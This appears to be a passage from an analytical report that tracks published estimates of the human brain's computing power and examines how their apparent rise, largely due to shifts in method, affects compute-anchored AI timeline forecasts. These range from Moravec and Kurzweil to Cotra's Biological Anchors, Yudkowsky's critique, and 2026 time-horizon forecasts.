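| 2020 | Carlsmith (image classifiers) | 10^15 to 10^16 | FLOP | functional | 10^17 |
| 2020 | Carlsmith (networks for the retina) | 10^16 to 10^20 | FLOP | functional | 10^17 |
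| 2020 | Carlsmith (network for one neuron) | 10^21 | FLOP | emulation | 10^17 |
| 2020 | Christiano | 10^14 or less | FLOP | communication | 10^17 |
| 2023 | Western Sydney University | 2.3 × 10^14 | synapse operations | synapse-counting | 10^18 |

### The medians before and after 2000

The medians below are this report's own calculation from the figures in the table. The calculation treats every unit as one FLOP, replaces each range with the geometric mean of its endpoints (10^13 for a range of 10^12 to 10^14), and groups von Neumann with those who counted synapses. When the number of figures is even, the median is the geometric mean of the middle two.

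| Method | Figures before 2000 | Median | Figures since 2000 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All methods together | 12 | 4 × 10^14 | 30 | 1.5 × 10^17 |
| Synapse-counting | 7 | 10^16 | 8 | 1.8 × 10^16 |
| Functional | 4 | 10^13 | 6 | 1.8 × 10^14 |
| Emulation | 0 | | 12 | 1.4 × 10^19 |
| Molecules | 0 | | 2 | 10^21 |
| Energy | 1 | 2 × 10^15 | 0 | |
| Communication | 0 | | 2 | 2.3 × 10^15 |

The pooled median rose about 360-fold. Anyone who collected brain estimates without noting the method used for each would conclude that the requirement had risen a great deal.

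Synapse-counting estimates rose less than twofold. The rise disappears if we leave out Dettmers's 10^21, which comes largely from multiplying numbers he should have added, or if we date Malickas's estimate to 1996, as the roadmap does, instead of 2007, as Carlsmith does. The rise becomes threefold if we move Kurzweil's 10^19 into this group because he reached it by counting synapses. The estimates changed little partly because lower firing rates offset the extra operations some later authors allowed per signal.

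The median across all methods can rise even if each method keeps giving the same answer. Suppose that counting synapses always gives 10^16 and simulating the brain always gives 10^19. If three synapse-count estimates are published in one decade, the median for that decade is 10^16. If three more are published in the next decade, along with four simulation estimates, the median for that decade is 10^19.

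A change in methods explains most of the rise in the published figures. The table has no emulation or molecular estimates from before 2000, but 14 of the 30 since then use those methods. Without them, the median since 2000 drops from 1.5 × 10^17 to 1.8 × 10^15, about four times the median before 2000. The remaining increase depends on von Neumann's estimate, which was published 18 years before any other in the table and left out synapses. Excluding it as well raises the earlier median to 1.8 × 10^15, the same as the later one.

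The emulation estimates don't rise steadily at a fixed level of detail either. For networks of simple neurons, Izhikevich's simulation implied about 4 × 10^17 in 2005, the roadmap gave 10^18 in 2008, and Modha gave 10^18 for the cortex alone in 2009. Carlsmith noticed that the roadmap's inputs of 10^15 connections, 10 operations and 1,000 steps per second multiply to 10^19, not 10^18. For neurons with branches, Markram's figure fell between 2006 and 2012.

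### Functional estimates before and after 1998

Functional estimates did rise, from a median of 10^13 to 1.8 × 10^14. All of the earlier increase came from Moravec, who raised his estimate from 10^12 in 1976 to 10^14 in 1998. Merkle's 1989 calculation from the retina falls in the middle of that range, but it isn't an independent check, because he cited Moravec's *Mind Children* for a fuller version of the same approach and thanked Moravec for his help.

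The estimates then stayed near 10^14 for about two decades. In 2005 Kurzweil and Bostrom each got 10^14 from models of hearing. Kurzweil reached the same figure in 2012 from the neocortex, which he thought consists of small units that each recognise a pattern. Simulating one unit takes about 3,000 calculations per cycle, or 300,000 per second at 100 cycles per second, so his total implies about 300 million units. Drexler's comparisons in 2019 gave less than any of these.

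Carlsmith's 2020 estimates from image classifiers and from networks that imitate the retina are higher, with middles of 3 × 10^15 and 10^18. They raise the later median only slightly, because there are just two. They are the only functional estimates since 1998 whose middle is more than about three times Moravec's. Carlsmith gave both less weight than his synapse count. It's too early to call them the start of a new rise.

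### Did the estimates keep ahead of the machines?

To stay out of reach, estimates of the brain's computing power would have to rise at least as fast as computer speeds over the long run. The speed of the fastest computer rose by 5.7 orders of magnitude between the Cray-2 in 1985 and Roadrunner in 2008, or about 0.25 per year. The roadmap gives a similar rate for 1993 to 2008, a tenfold gain every 3.7 years.

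The typical estimate before 2000 dates from about 1989 and the typical later one from about 2009. Over those twenty years the pooled median rose by about 0.13 orders of magnitude per year, half as fast as the machines. Synapse-counting estimates rose by about 0.01 per year. Moravec's figures rose by 0.09 per year from 1976 to 1998, but the fastest machine gained about twice that in the same period. Although the change of method inflated the pooled median, its rise only slowed the rate at which computers caught up. Fugaku passed 1.5 × 10^17 in 2020.

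Splitting the later figures at the end of 2008 gives further evidence against the idea that people keep raising their estimates as computers improve. The 13 figures from 2002 to 2008 have a median of 10^19, and the 17 from 2009 to 2023 have a median of about 5 × 10^16. The median therefore fell nearly 200-fold while supercomputers went from a petaflop to an exaflop. The mix of methods explains this drop too, because emulation and molecular estimates made up nine of the 13 figures in the first group but only five of the 17 in the second.

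Before 2000, every estimate in the table was above the speed of the fastest computer of its day. Eight of the 30 later figures were below the speed of the fastest machine when they appeared, including six of the nine published from 2017 onward. Three of those six come from Carlsmith's review, counting one he reports from Christiano, so they are not six separate opinions. Still, an author determined to keep the brain ahead of computers would not have published any of them.

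### Disagreement between contemporaries

J. Storrs Hall, an AI and nanotechnology writer, put some of the disagreement on a single scale in his 2007 book *Beyond AI*, which the Foresight Institute later excerpted. He rated computers by the power of ten of their operations per second, so a machine with 10^14 scores 14. He gave a top-end personal computer 11 and named three possible ratings for human-level AI after well-known people:

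| Human equivalent | Rating | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Minsky | 11 | Marvin Minsky's view that existing computers were adequate |
| Moravec | 13.5 | the average of 13 and 14 from Moravec's books |
| Kurzweil | 16 | simulation of neurons firing |

For the Kurzweil rating, Hall added the powers of ten for up to 100 billion neurons (11), 10,000 connections each (4) and 100 firings per second (2). He reduced the total from 17 to 16 because the inputs were maximums and the brain doesn't always run at full capacity. His scale, which dates from a single year, covers five orders of magnitude, twice the pooled rise between the periods before and after 2000. Hardware at a given price would take 20 years to get from Minsky's rating to Kurzweil's under Hall's rule that computers gain 2.5 orders of magnitude per decade.

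Minsky's rating differs from the others because Hall took it from the speed of a current PC. If someone says in every decade that the computers of the day are good enough, and a list records that opinion as a computer speed, the figure will rise exactly as fast as the hardware. McCarthy's view in 1976 would have scored about 6, the rating of a PDP-10, so the same opinion would have risen five orders of magnitude on Hall's scale in thirty years.

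Hall preferred Moravec's rating and had expected a machine of that power to cost $1,000 by about 2020. In 2009 he wrote that graphics processors had beaten his forecast. A couple of teraflops then cost about $500, so a hobbyist could afford a machine at Moravec's level. Hall did not change the rating, and said he would be happy to try to build an AI on such hardware.

The AI Impacts (2015) survey covers a much wider range, from 10^12 to 10^28. The bottom of the range matches the low end of Merkle's retina-based estimate, and the top is the figure the roadmap attributes to Tuszynski. If Carlsmith's figure for Tuszynski is the correct one, the survey's highest estimate becomes the roadmap's 10^25, and the range shrinks by three orders of magnitude. AI Impacts said it had not reviewed the estimates it copied from the roadmap and that some "do not appear superficially credible".

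The choice of method and level of detail changes the estimate far more than the year of publication does. Merkle published estimates of 10^12 and 10^16 in the same article. Moravec's and Bostrom's 1998 estimates differed by a factor of a thousand, and in 2008 the estimates for the three levels of detail that Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop favoured spanned seven orders of magnitude. Estimates that vary this widely can support almost any claim about a trend.

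### How far to trust the comparison

The 42 figures come from 24 authors or groups. Six authors (Moravec, Merkle, Kurzweil, Bostrom, Markram and Carlsmith) produced 20 of the figures, not counting the roadmap. Replacing each author's figures in each period with their median, and treating the roadmap as one author, reduces the pooled rise from 360-fold to about 30-fold. The functional group has only four figures before 2000, so one more estimate from the 1980s could change its median noticeably.

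Treating every unit as a FLOP is also crude. Merkle considered an analogue addition a larger operation than a synapse operation, and thought it unsurprising that the brain could do fewer of them. The roadmap found that the ratio of FLOP/s to MIPS varied by at least two orders of magnitude between computers. This variation matters most for the functional estimates, because Moravec used instructions and most later authors used calculations or FLOP/s. For the synapse-counting estimates, the choice between counting signals and counting bits matters more. Counting signals for Martins and colleagues lowers the later median to about 7 × 10^15, which turns the slight rise into a slight fall.

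Lists of estimates introduce errors of their own. The roadmap lists an undated estimate of 2 × 10^12 from someone named Seitz, but the inputs beside it (at least 50 billion neurons, 20,000 synapses each and 40 firings per second) multiply to at least 4 × 10^16. It also lists an unattributed estimate of 1.2 × 10^18 for neurons with 10,000 compartments, which allows 1,200 operations per compartment. In the figures Carlsmith uses for the same equations, 1,200 operations cover one millisecond, so a full second would need a thousand times as many. The table above omits both estimates.

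Copying can hide a real change, as it does with Moravec's estimates. Carlsmith lists Moravec's 1988 estimate as 10^14, and the roadmap puts his books and papers from 1988 to 1999 in a single row with that number. Hall gives 10^13 for one book and 10^14 for a later one, which agrees with Moravec's own account. A reader who relied on Carlsmith's list or the roadmap's would miss the clearest case of an author raising his estimate while using the same method.

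The longer lists also overlap. AI Impacts reproduced the roadmap's table. Carlsmith drew his literature review from the roadmap and from Martins and colleagues, then added other estimates he had come across. Sandberg and Bostrom were planning for brain emulation, and AI Impacts and Open Philanthropy wanted to forecast AI, so they were more likely to find estimates by people who shared those interests. A neuroscientist who thought the question meaningless would not have published an estimate.

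## What a changing estimate does to a forecast built on it

A compute-anchored timeline, such as Moravec's or Kurzweil's, is a forecast of when AI will reach some level, derived from when a given amount of computing becomes available or affordable. If that amount is a brain compute estimate, the date depends on how far computers are from the estimate, how fast they are improving, and how fast the estimate itself is rising. In orders of magnitude,

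years until computers reach the estimate = present gap ÷ (hardware growth per year − drift per year).

For example, Moravec's 1998 estimate was 10^14, and in June 1997 ASCI Red ran at 1.1 × 10^12, which is 1.96 orders of magnitude lower. The fastest supercomputers were gaining about 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, so a fixed estimate gives

1.96 ÷ 0.25 = 7.8 years,

or early 2005. BlueGene/L passed 10^14 that June. If Moravec had kept raising his estimate at his earlier average of 0.09 orders of magnitude a year, the gap would have taken

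1.96 ÷ (0.25 − 0.09) = 12 years

to close, and computers would have caught up in 2009, at about 10^15.

Raising the estimate once by a factor of ten delays the forecast date by a fixed amount. If computing power doubles every 18 months, a tenfold gain takes 3.3 doublings, or about five years. If it grows fivefold a year, which developers can sustain for a while by spending more and buying better chips, the delay is about 1.4 years. Carlsmith's range of 10^13 to 10^17 therefore means 20 years of uncertainty at the slower rate and less than six at the faster one.

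A continuing rise in the estimate matters more when hardware improves slowly. The table shows how many years it takes to close a gap of four orders of magnitude.

| Yearly rise in the estimate (orders of magnitude) | Computing doubles every 18 months | Computing grows fivefold a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 5.7 |
| 0.01, the rise in synapse-counting estimates | 21 | 5.8 |
| 0.13, the rise in all published estimates pooled | 57 | 7.0 |
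| 0.25, the rise in supercomputer speeds | never | 8.9 |

The rise in the pooled estimates came mostly from a change of method, so a forecaster has no reason to project it forward. A forecaster who mistook it for a continuing trend would nearly triple the predicted wait at the slower rate.

### What each explanation of a rise implies

If people raise the estimate because computers have caught up with it, we learn nothing about the brain from the new estimate that we couldn't learn from the hardware trend. Suppose someone always puts the brain a thousand times beyond the fastest machine. If machines improve by 0.25 orders of magnitude a year, that person will forecast that computers will catch up in 12 years, whatever year it is.

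Discoveries about neurons are different, because we can learn something new from them. But a forecaster who expects future discoveries to raise the estimate by an order of magnitude should raise it now. They then have no reason to expect a further rise, and including the same increase as drift would count it twice. They also need a reason to expect a rise at all, because estimates can fall. Between 2020 and 2023, researchers reduced the estimated computation needed to imitate one simulated neuron by a factor of about 2,000.

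If the target has changed, the forecaster has to settle on one before calculating a date. Supercomputers passed 10^14 in 2005 and 10^18 in 2022, but are still far from the 10^22 that the 2008 roadmap gave for simulating the brain's electrical behaviour in detail. A forecast of when machines will do people's work shouldn't switch from one of these figures to another just because the date for the lower one has passed.

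### From running a brain to training one

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, gave the brain figure a new use in forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The blogger Scott Alexander (2022) explained her calculation step by step in *Biological Anchors*.

Cotra started with run compute, the operations per second needed to operate a system. She took 10^15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith's work and raised it to 10^16, because comparisons of natural and human designs, and of AI systems and animals, suggested that engineered systems would use computing less efficiently than evolved ones. Fugaku was already faster than that. But producing a modern machine learning system takes far more computing than running it, so Cotra estimated training compute, the total number of operations needed to produce the system.

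She assumed that each of the network's parameters, its adjustable numbers, accounts for about 10 operations per second:

10^16 ÷ 10 = 10^15 parameters.

GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had about 10^11 parameters. Cotra estimated from past machine-learning projects that training a network of 10^15 parameters would take at least 10^30 FLOP. The total depends on the horizon, which is roughly how long a system must act before it receives feedback on its performance. She considered horizons of minutes, hours and years, each requiring a thousand times as much training as the one before.

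She also made three estimates by other routes. A human childhood lasts about 10^9 seconds, so a brain running at 10^15 FLOP/s performs

10^15 × 10^9 = 10^24 FLOP

while growing up. For evolution, she multiplied the time since animals first had neurons by the number of animals alive and the computing in each one's nervous system:

10^16 seconds × 10^20 animals × 10^5 FLOP/s = 10^41 FLOP.

The remaining estimate treated the information in the human genome as the parameters to be learned.

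| Basis of the estimate | Training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Brain-sized network, horizon of minutes | 10^30 | 20% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of hours | 10^33 | 30% |
| Brain-sized network, horizon of years | 10^36 | 15% |
| One human childhood | 10^24 | 5% |
| Evolution | 10^41 | 10% |
| Human genome | 10^33 | 10% |

Cotra assigned the other 10 percent to the possibility that no realistic amount of computing would be enough with the ideas of 2020. In that year a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP, so 10^33 FLOP would have cost ten quadrillion dollars. She then projected falling prices, better algorithms and higher spending, and arrived at a 10 percent chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50 percent by 2052 and almost 80 percent by 2100.

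### How much the date depended on the brain figure

If the brain needs ten times as much compute to run, a brain-sized network has ten times as many parameters. It also needs more training examples, and if their number grows in proportion to the parameters, training compute rises a hundredfold. The childhood estimate would rise only tenfold, and the evolution estimate doesn't use the human brain.

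Cotra's assumptions allow a rough conversion of errors in the brain estimate into years. She assumed that spending would double every two years after 2025, that the price of computing would halve about every 2.5 years, and that better algorithms would halve the computing required every two to three years. Together, these increase the computing a project can buy, relative to what a given goal requires, tenfold about every 2.6 years. A tenfold error in the brain figure therefore shifts most of her dates by 2.6 to 5 years, and a hundredfold error shifts them by up to ten years. Choosing a horizon of years instead of minutes shifts the date by about 15 years.

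Alexander chose sceptical settings for the weights, the spending limit, economic growth and both halving times, but didn't change the brain figure. Together, his changes moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065.

The rate of algorithmic progress proved most important. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Alexander compared Cotra's assumptions with later measurements compiled by John Crox. Cotra had expected effective compute, which combines the amount of computing with the efficiency of the algorithms, to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Most of the difference came from algorithms, which became three times as efficient each year instead of the 1.3 times she had assumed. Over ten years, that gap in algorithmic progress grows to 3.6 orders of magnitude, almost the full width of Carlsmith's range.

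Cotra had written that she spent less time on algorithmic progress than on any other main part of the model. She relied mostly on one paper, which found that the computing needed to match a 2012 image classifier had halved every 16 months. She assumed slower progress for transformative AI, because researchers can optimise directly for a narrow benchmark. Later research suggested instead that algorithms improve faster on harder tasks, where more of the easy gains remain.

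### Yudkowsky's argument against using the brain

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the future of AI since the 1990s, argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that even an accurate estimate of the brain's computing power can't be used to predict when human-level AI will arrive. He wrote the piece as a dialogue with imaginary versions of Moravec and Open Philanthropy. In his view, the date depends on how much computing is available, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing they need at each level of knowledge. Forecasters can plot the first, but they don't know how to plot the other two.

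In the crossing-date formula, Yudkowsky's requirement has negative drift because it falls as people learn more. But nobody knows where it starts or how fast it falls, and we can't get either number from the brain. He compared forecasting from the brain's computing power to forecasting human-level AI for the year when engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts, about what a brain uses. We can see that the energy forecast is absurd because we know how differently brains and computers use energy. Yudkowsky thought they would use computation just as differently, and that forecasters miss this because they don't know how a brain or a future AI computes.

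Yudkowsky was confident that a mind as capable as a person's could run on less computing than a brain uses. A neuron can fire perhaps 200 times a second, so the brain has to do many things in parallel that a fast chip could do in sequence. The chip can imitate parallel work one step at a time, but a slow parallel machine can't always speed up a long sequence of steps. He therefore thought Moravec's figure of 10^13 was more than a human-level AI would strictly need. He also thought the date he attributed to Moravec was too early, which is consistent because nobody knew how to write the program, even with enough computing power.

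Holden Karnofsky, then Open Philanthropy's chief executive, answered the comparison with energy in *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors* (2021). He said he would take a forecast based on power use seriously if AI improved steadily as it used more power, seemed insect-like when it used about as much power as an insect, and was starting to do well at vision and speech as its power use approached the brain's. He thought computation, unlike power use, had this kind of record. This is a good reason to watch computation, but the fact that AI generally improves with more computation doesn't show that it will reach human level at the brain's estimated computing power.

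### Platt's law and what Moravec had predicted

Yudkowsky also invoked Platt's law, a half-serious rule from the writer Charles Platt that every forecast puts strong AI thirty years ahead. Cotra's median was 32 years ahead. If people raised brain estimates as fast as computers improved, forecasts would keep putting strong AI the same number of years away, as Platt's law says. But a forecaster could get the same result with a fixed brain estimate by adjusting something else, and Yudkowsky suspected that Open Philanthropy's allowance for algorithmic progress had served that purpose.

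The law fits past forecasts only loosely. According to Alexander, Moravec's 1988 forecast and Kurzweil's 2001 forecast were both 22 years ahead. The writer Vernor Vinge's 1993 forecast was 30 years ahead, but he knew about the law and may have been joking. Matthew Barnett fitted a line to past forecasts and found that it would have put Cotra's date more than 30 years ahead. When he left out forecasts beyond 2100, the median was 25 years ahead. Karnofsky's median was 40 years ahead. Alexander also considered a weaker version of the law, in which the forecast date gets later by about a year every year. He thought this was roughly true when he compared 1960 with the present, but not clearly true after 1980.

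The figure of 22 years for Moravec depends on a disputed reading of his book. Yudkowsky's imaginary Moravec predicts strong AI in about 2010, once a supercomputer reaches 10^13 operations per second. Paul Christiano called this a misreading because Moravec predicted only that such a machine would cost $10 million before 2010 and $1,000 by 2030. Others pointed to a heading in the book that Moravec used to promise human equivalence in 40 years, which means 2028. Moravec also described robots working beside people in half a century, reasoning better than we do and perceiving about as well. Yudkowsky suggested that Moravec might have updated the argument in 1998, after ten more years had made the earlier prediction look less likely, but Moravec did not postpone his date for the $1,000 machine that year.

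If Christiano reads Moravec correctly, the main date in Moravec's forecast hasn't arrived yet. Karnofsky thought the forecast was impressive even if it meant 2010 to 2020, because he compared it with most people's assumption that nothing of the kind was close. Beating that assumption is a low standard for judging a specific date, but a fair one for judging whether Moravec's method was better than ignoring the subject.

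### Why computing might still matter

Yudkowsky's argument would be strongest if progress depended mainly on ideas that arrive independently of hardware. Carl Shulman, an independent researcher, replied that AI had improved through more computing, more human effort and the passage of time. He added that computing had grown by many orders of magnitude, while effort had grown by only a few. More powerful machines also help researchers find better algorithms by letting them run more experiments. Shulman therefore thought a forecast should include all three factors and give computing the most attention.

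Chess gives some support to both sides. Christiano examined what it would have taken to win the 1995 world computer chess championship. A modern program could have won with about a fiftieth of the computing, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of the winner's computing by far more than a factor of a thousand, so hardware had contributed more by that measure. But the programs of 1995 could hardly have reached the standard of 2015 on any computer, so reaching that standard depended on better software.

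Another researcher, Vanessa Kosoy, asked whether any amount of computing power would let an early scripted chatbot match GPT-3. Mark Xu replied that each algorithm improves with more computing power only within a certain range, and that new algorithms mostly extend that range. If researchers find new algorithms soon after the necessary hardware becomes available, the amount of computing power can still be a useful guide to progress. But that doesn't mean the estimate of the brain's computing power marks the point where AI becomes as capable as a person.

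In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky agreed with most of the specific criticisms he had heard of Cotra's method but still found it useful. In his reply to Yudkowsky, he treated her calculation as a soft upper bound on when transformative AI will arrive. By the time someone can afford to train a brain-sized network by brute force, developers will probably have built transformative AI that way or found a cheaper way. Overestimating the brain's computing power makes this bound less informative, but not wrong. The bound fails if brute force wouldn't work at all, which Yudkowsky thought likely. He suspected that the design behind GPT-3 would stop improving not far beyond that model's level.

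Alexander was unsure about the argument. He imagined a Victorian scientist who notices that the Moon travels through space and predicts that spaceships will arrive in the year when ships grow as large as the Moon. He thought Cotra could be making the same mistake. But Christiano's comparisons suggested that human designs usually come within a few orders of magnitude of natural ones, and Shulman's case that computing drives progress persuaded him. He concluded that the report deserved some weight, though it mostly confirmed what he already believed.

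Events since then have supported Cotra's method more than Yudkowsky's doubts about it. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* observes that AI has kept improving as computing power has grown, and that no new approach has replaced deep learning. Yudkowsky was right, though, that Cotra's dates were too late. He had reasoned that if deep learning was going to take until the 2050s, someone would find a faster method first, but deep learning itself improved faster than she expected.

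### A higher bar or a correction?

Switching from run compute to training compute raised the requirement enormously. A machine running at 10^16 FLOP/s performs about 3 × 10^23 operations in a year, so it would take about three billion years to perform 10^33. Supercomputers had passed 10^16 FLOP/s nine years before Cotra's report, so the change could look like another case of raising the requirement after machines had met it.

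Most of the evidence suggests that adding training compute to the estimate was a correction. Training GPT-3 on the sort of computer that runs it would have taken tens or hundreds of years, so developers already knew that training takes far more computation than running the trained system. Cotra did not have to infer this from the failure of fast computers to think. Yudkowsky agreed that Moravec had left out training, but argued that nobody could have known to include it in 1988, when programmers wrote a chess program and ran it without training it, and neural networks with many layers didn't work. He thought the next unforeseen change of method would make Cotra's quantity as irrelevant as Moravec's. Training compute has remained relevant so far, since increasing it has continued to produce better systems.

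The size of the correction is less certain. Cotra's estimates ranged over 17 orders of magnitude, and she used her judgement to weight them. The lowest, 10^24 operations for one childhood, was only about ten times what training GPT-3 had taken. Alexander doubted it partly because, if it were right, OpenAI would have stumbled on human-level AI while working on GPT-3's successor. A forecaster who reasons this way does raise the requirement because computers have almost reached it. This is reasonable, since a system's failure at a given size is evidence that more computing is needed. But the requirement then partly reflects how much computing people have already tried, so it no longer gives an independent reason to expect success at the new level.

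In *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) moved her median forecast for transformative AI from about 2050 to about 2040, with a 15 percent chance by 2030, 35 percent by 2036 and 60 percent by 2050. Her main reasons were that less capable systems might be transformative than she had assumed, that training with short horizons might be enough, and that AI was progressing surprisingly fast. None of these was a new estimate of the brain's computing power, but the first two lowered the computing requirement. Supercomputers had already passed her figure for run-time computing power many times over by 2020.

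### Brain figures in the forecasts of 2025 and 2026

GPT-3 took about 10^23 FLOP to train in 2020. If the largest training runs have since grown 3.6-fold a year, the rate of growth in actual computing that Crox used, those of 2026 take about

10^23 × 3.6^6 = 2 × 10^26 FLOP.

The same number appeared earlier as Cotra's forecast for effective compute, but here it covers the hardware alone. Including better algorithms, the equivalent by the methods of 2020 is

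10^23 × 10.7^6 = 1.5 × 10^29 FLOP.

That is past Cotra's childhood figure, close to her lowest figure for a brain-sized network, and 3.8 orders of magnitude below the 10^33 she weighted most heavily. At 10.7-fold a year, effective compute gains 1.03 orders of magnitude annually, so

3.8 ÷ 1.03 = 3.7 years,

which gives about 2030. Crox got the same year by putting the new growth rates into a 2023 version of Cotra's model by Tom Davidson, which allows for AI speeding up its own development. Both results assume that growth continues at this rate. If the brain needs ten times as much run compute, the date moves back by at most about two years.

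Run compute is harder to state, because the companies behind the leading systems seldom publish their size. A language model performs about two operations per active parameter for each word fragment it produces. A model with 10^12 active parameters, producing 100 fragments a second, would therefore need

2 × 10^12 × 100 = 2 × 10^14 FLOP/s,

about the same as Moravec's estimate for the brain. The size and speed are assumptions, but they show that a single copy of a large model can run within Carlsmith's range.

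Such systems can do much of what people do, but not all of it. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task it completes half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which has a horizon of at least 16 hours, the most that METR's current tasks can measure reliably. A model still fails half the tasks at its horizon. No system has yet reached the level that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls an Automated Coder, at which the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

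The AI Futures Project (2026) forecasts when that will happen from effective compute, as Cotra did, but sets the requirement from METR's time horizons for coding instead of from the brain. Its August 2026 update moved its dates slightly earlier. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) starts from the length of task AI can complete instead of an amount of computing. It assumes that this length doubles every 170 days, and finds that systems would complete month-long tasks 80 percent of the time in about four years. The author thought AI research might speed up substantially at that point, but had little confidence in a projection so far ahead, partly because growth in computing would probably be slowing by then.

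These forecasts replace the brain figure with a measure that researchers can check against working systems every few months. But forecasters still have to decide how long a task AI must complete, and how reliably, before it can take over a job. The AI Futures Project has guessed that AI would begin seriously accelerating its own development once it could complete tasks lasting between a few weeks and a few months. Forecasters can raise that requirement when systems reach it, just as they could raise a brain estimate. At Redwood's doubling time, making the required task ten times longer moves the predicted date back by about a year and a half.
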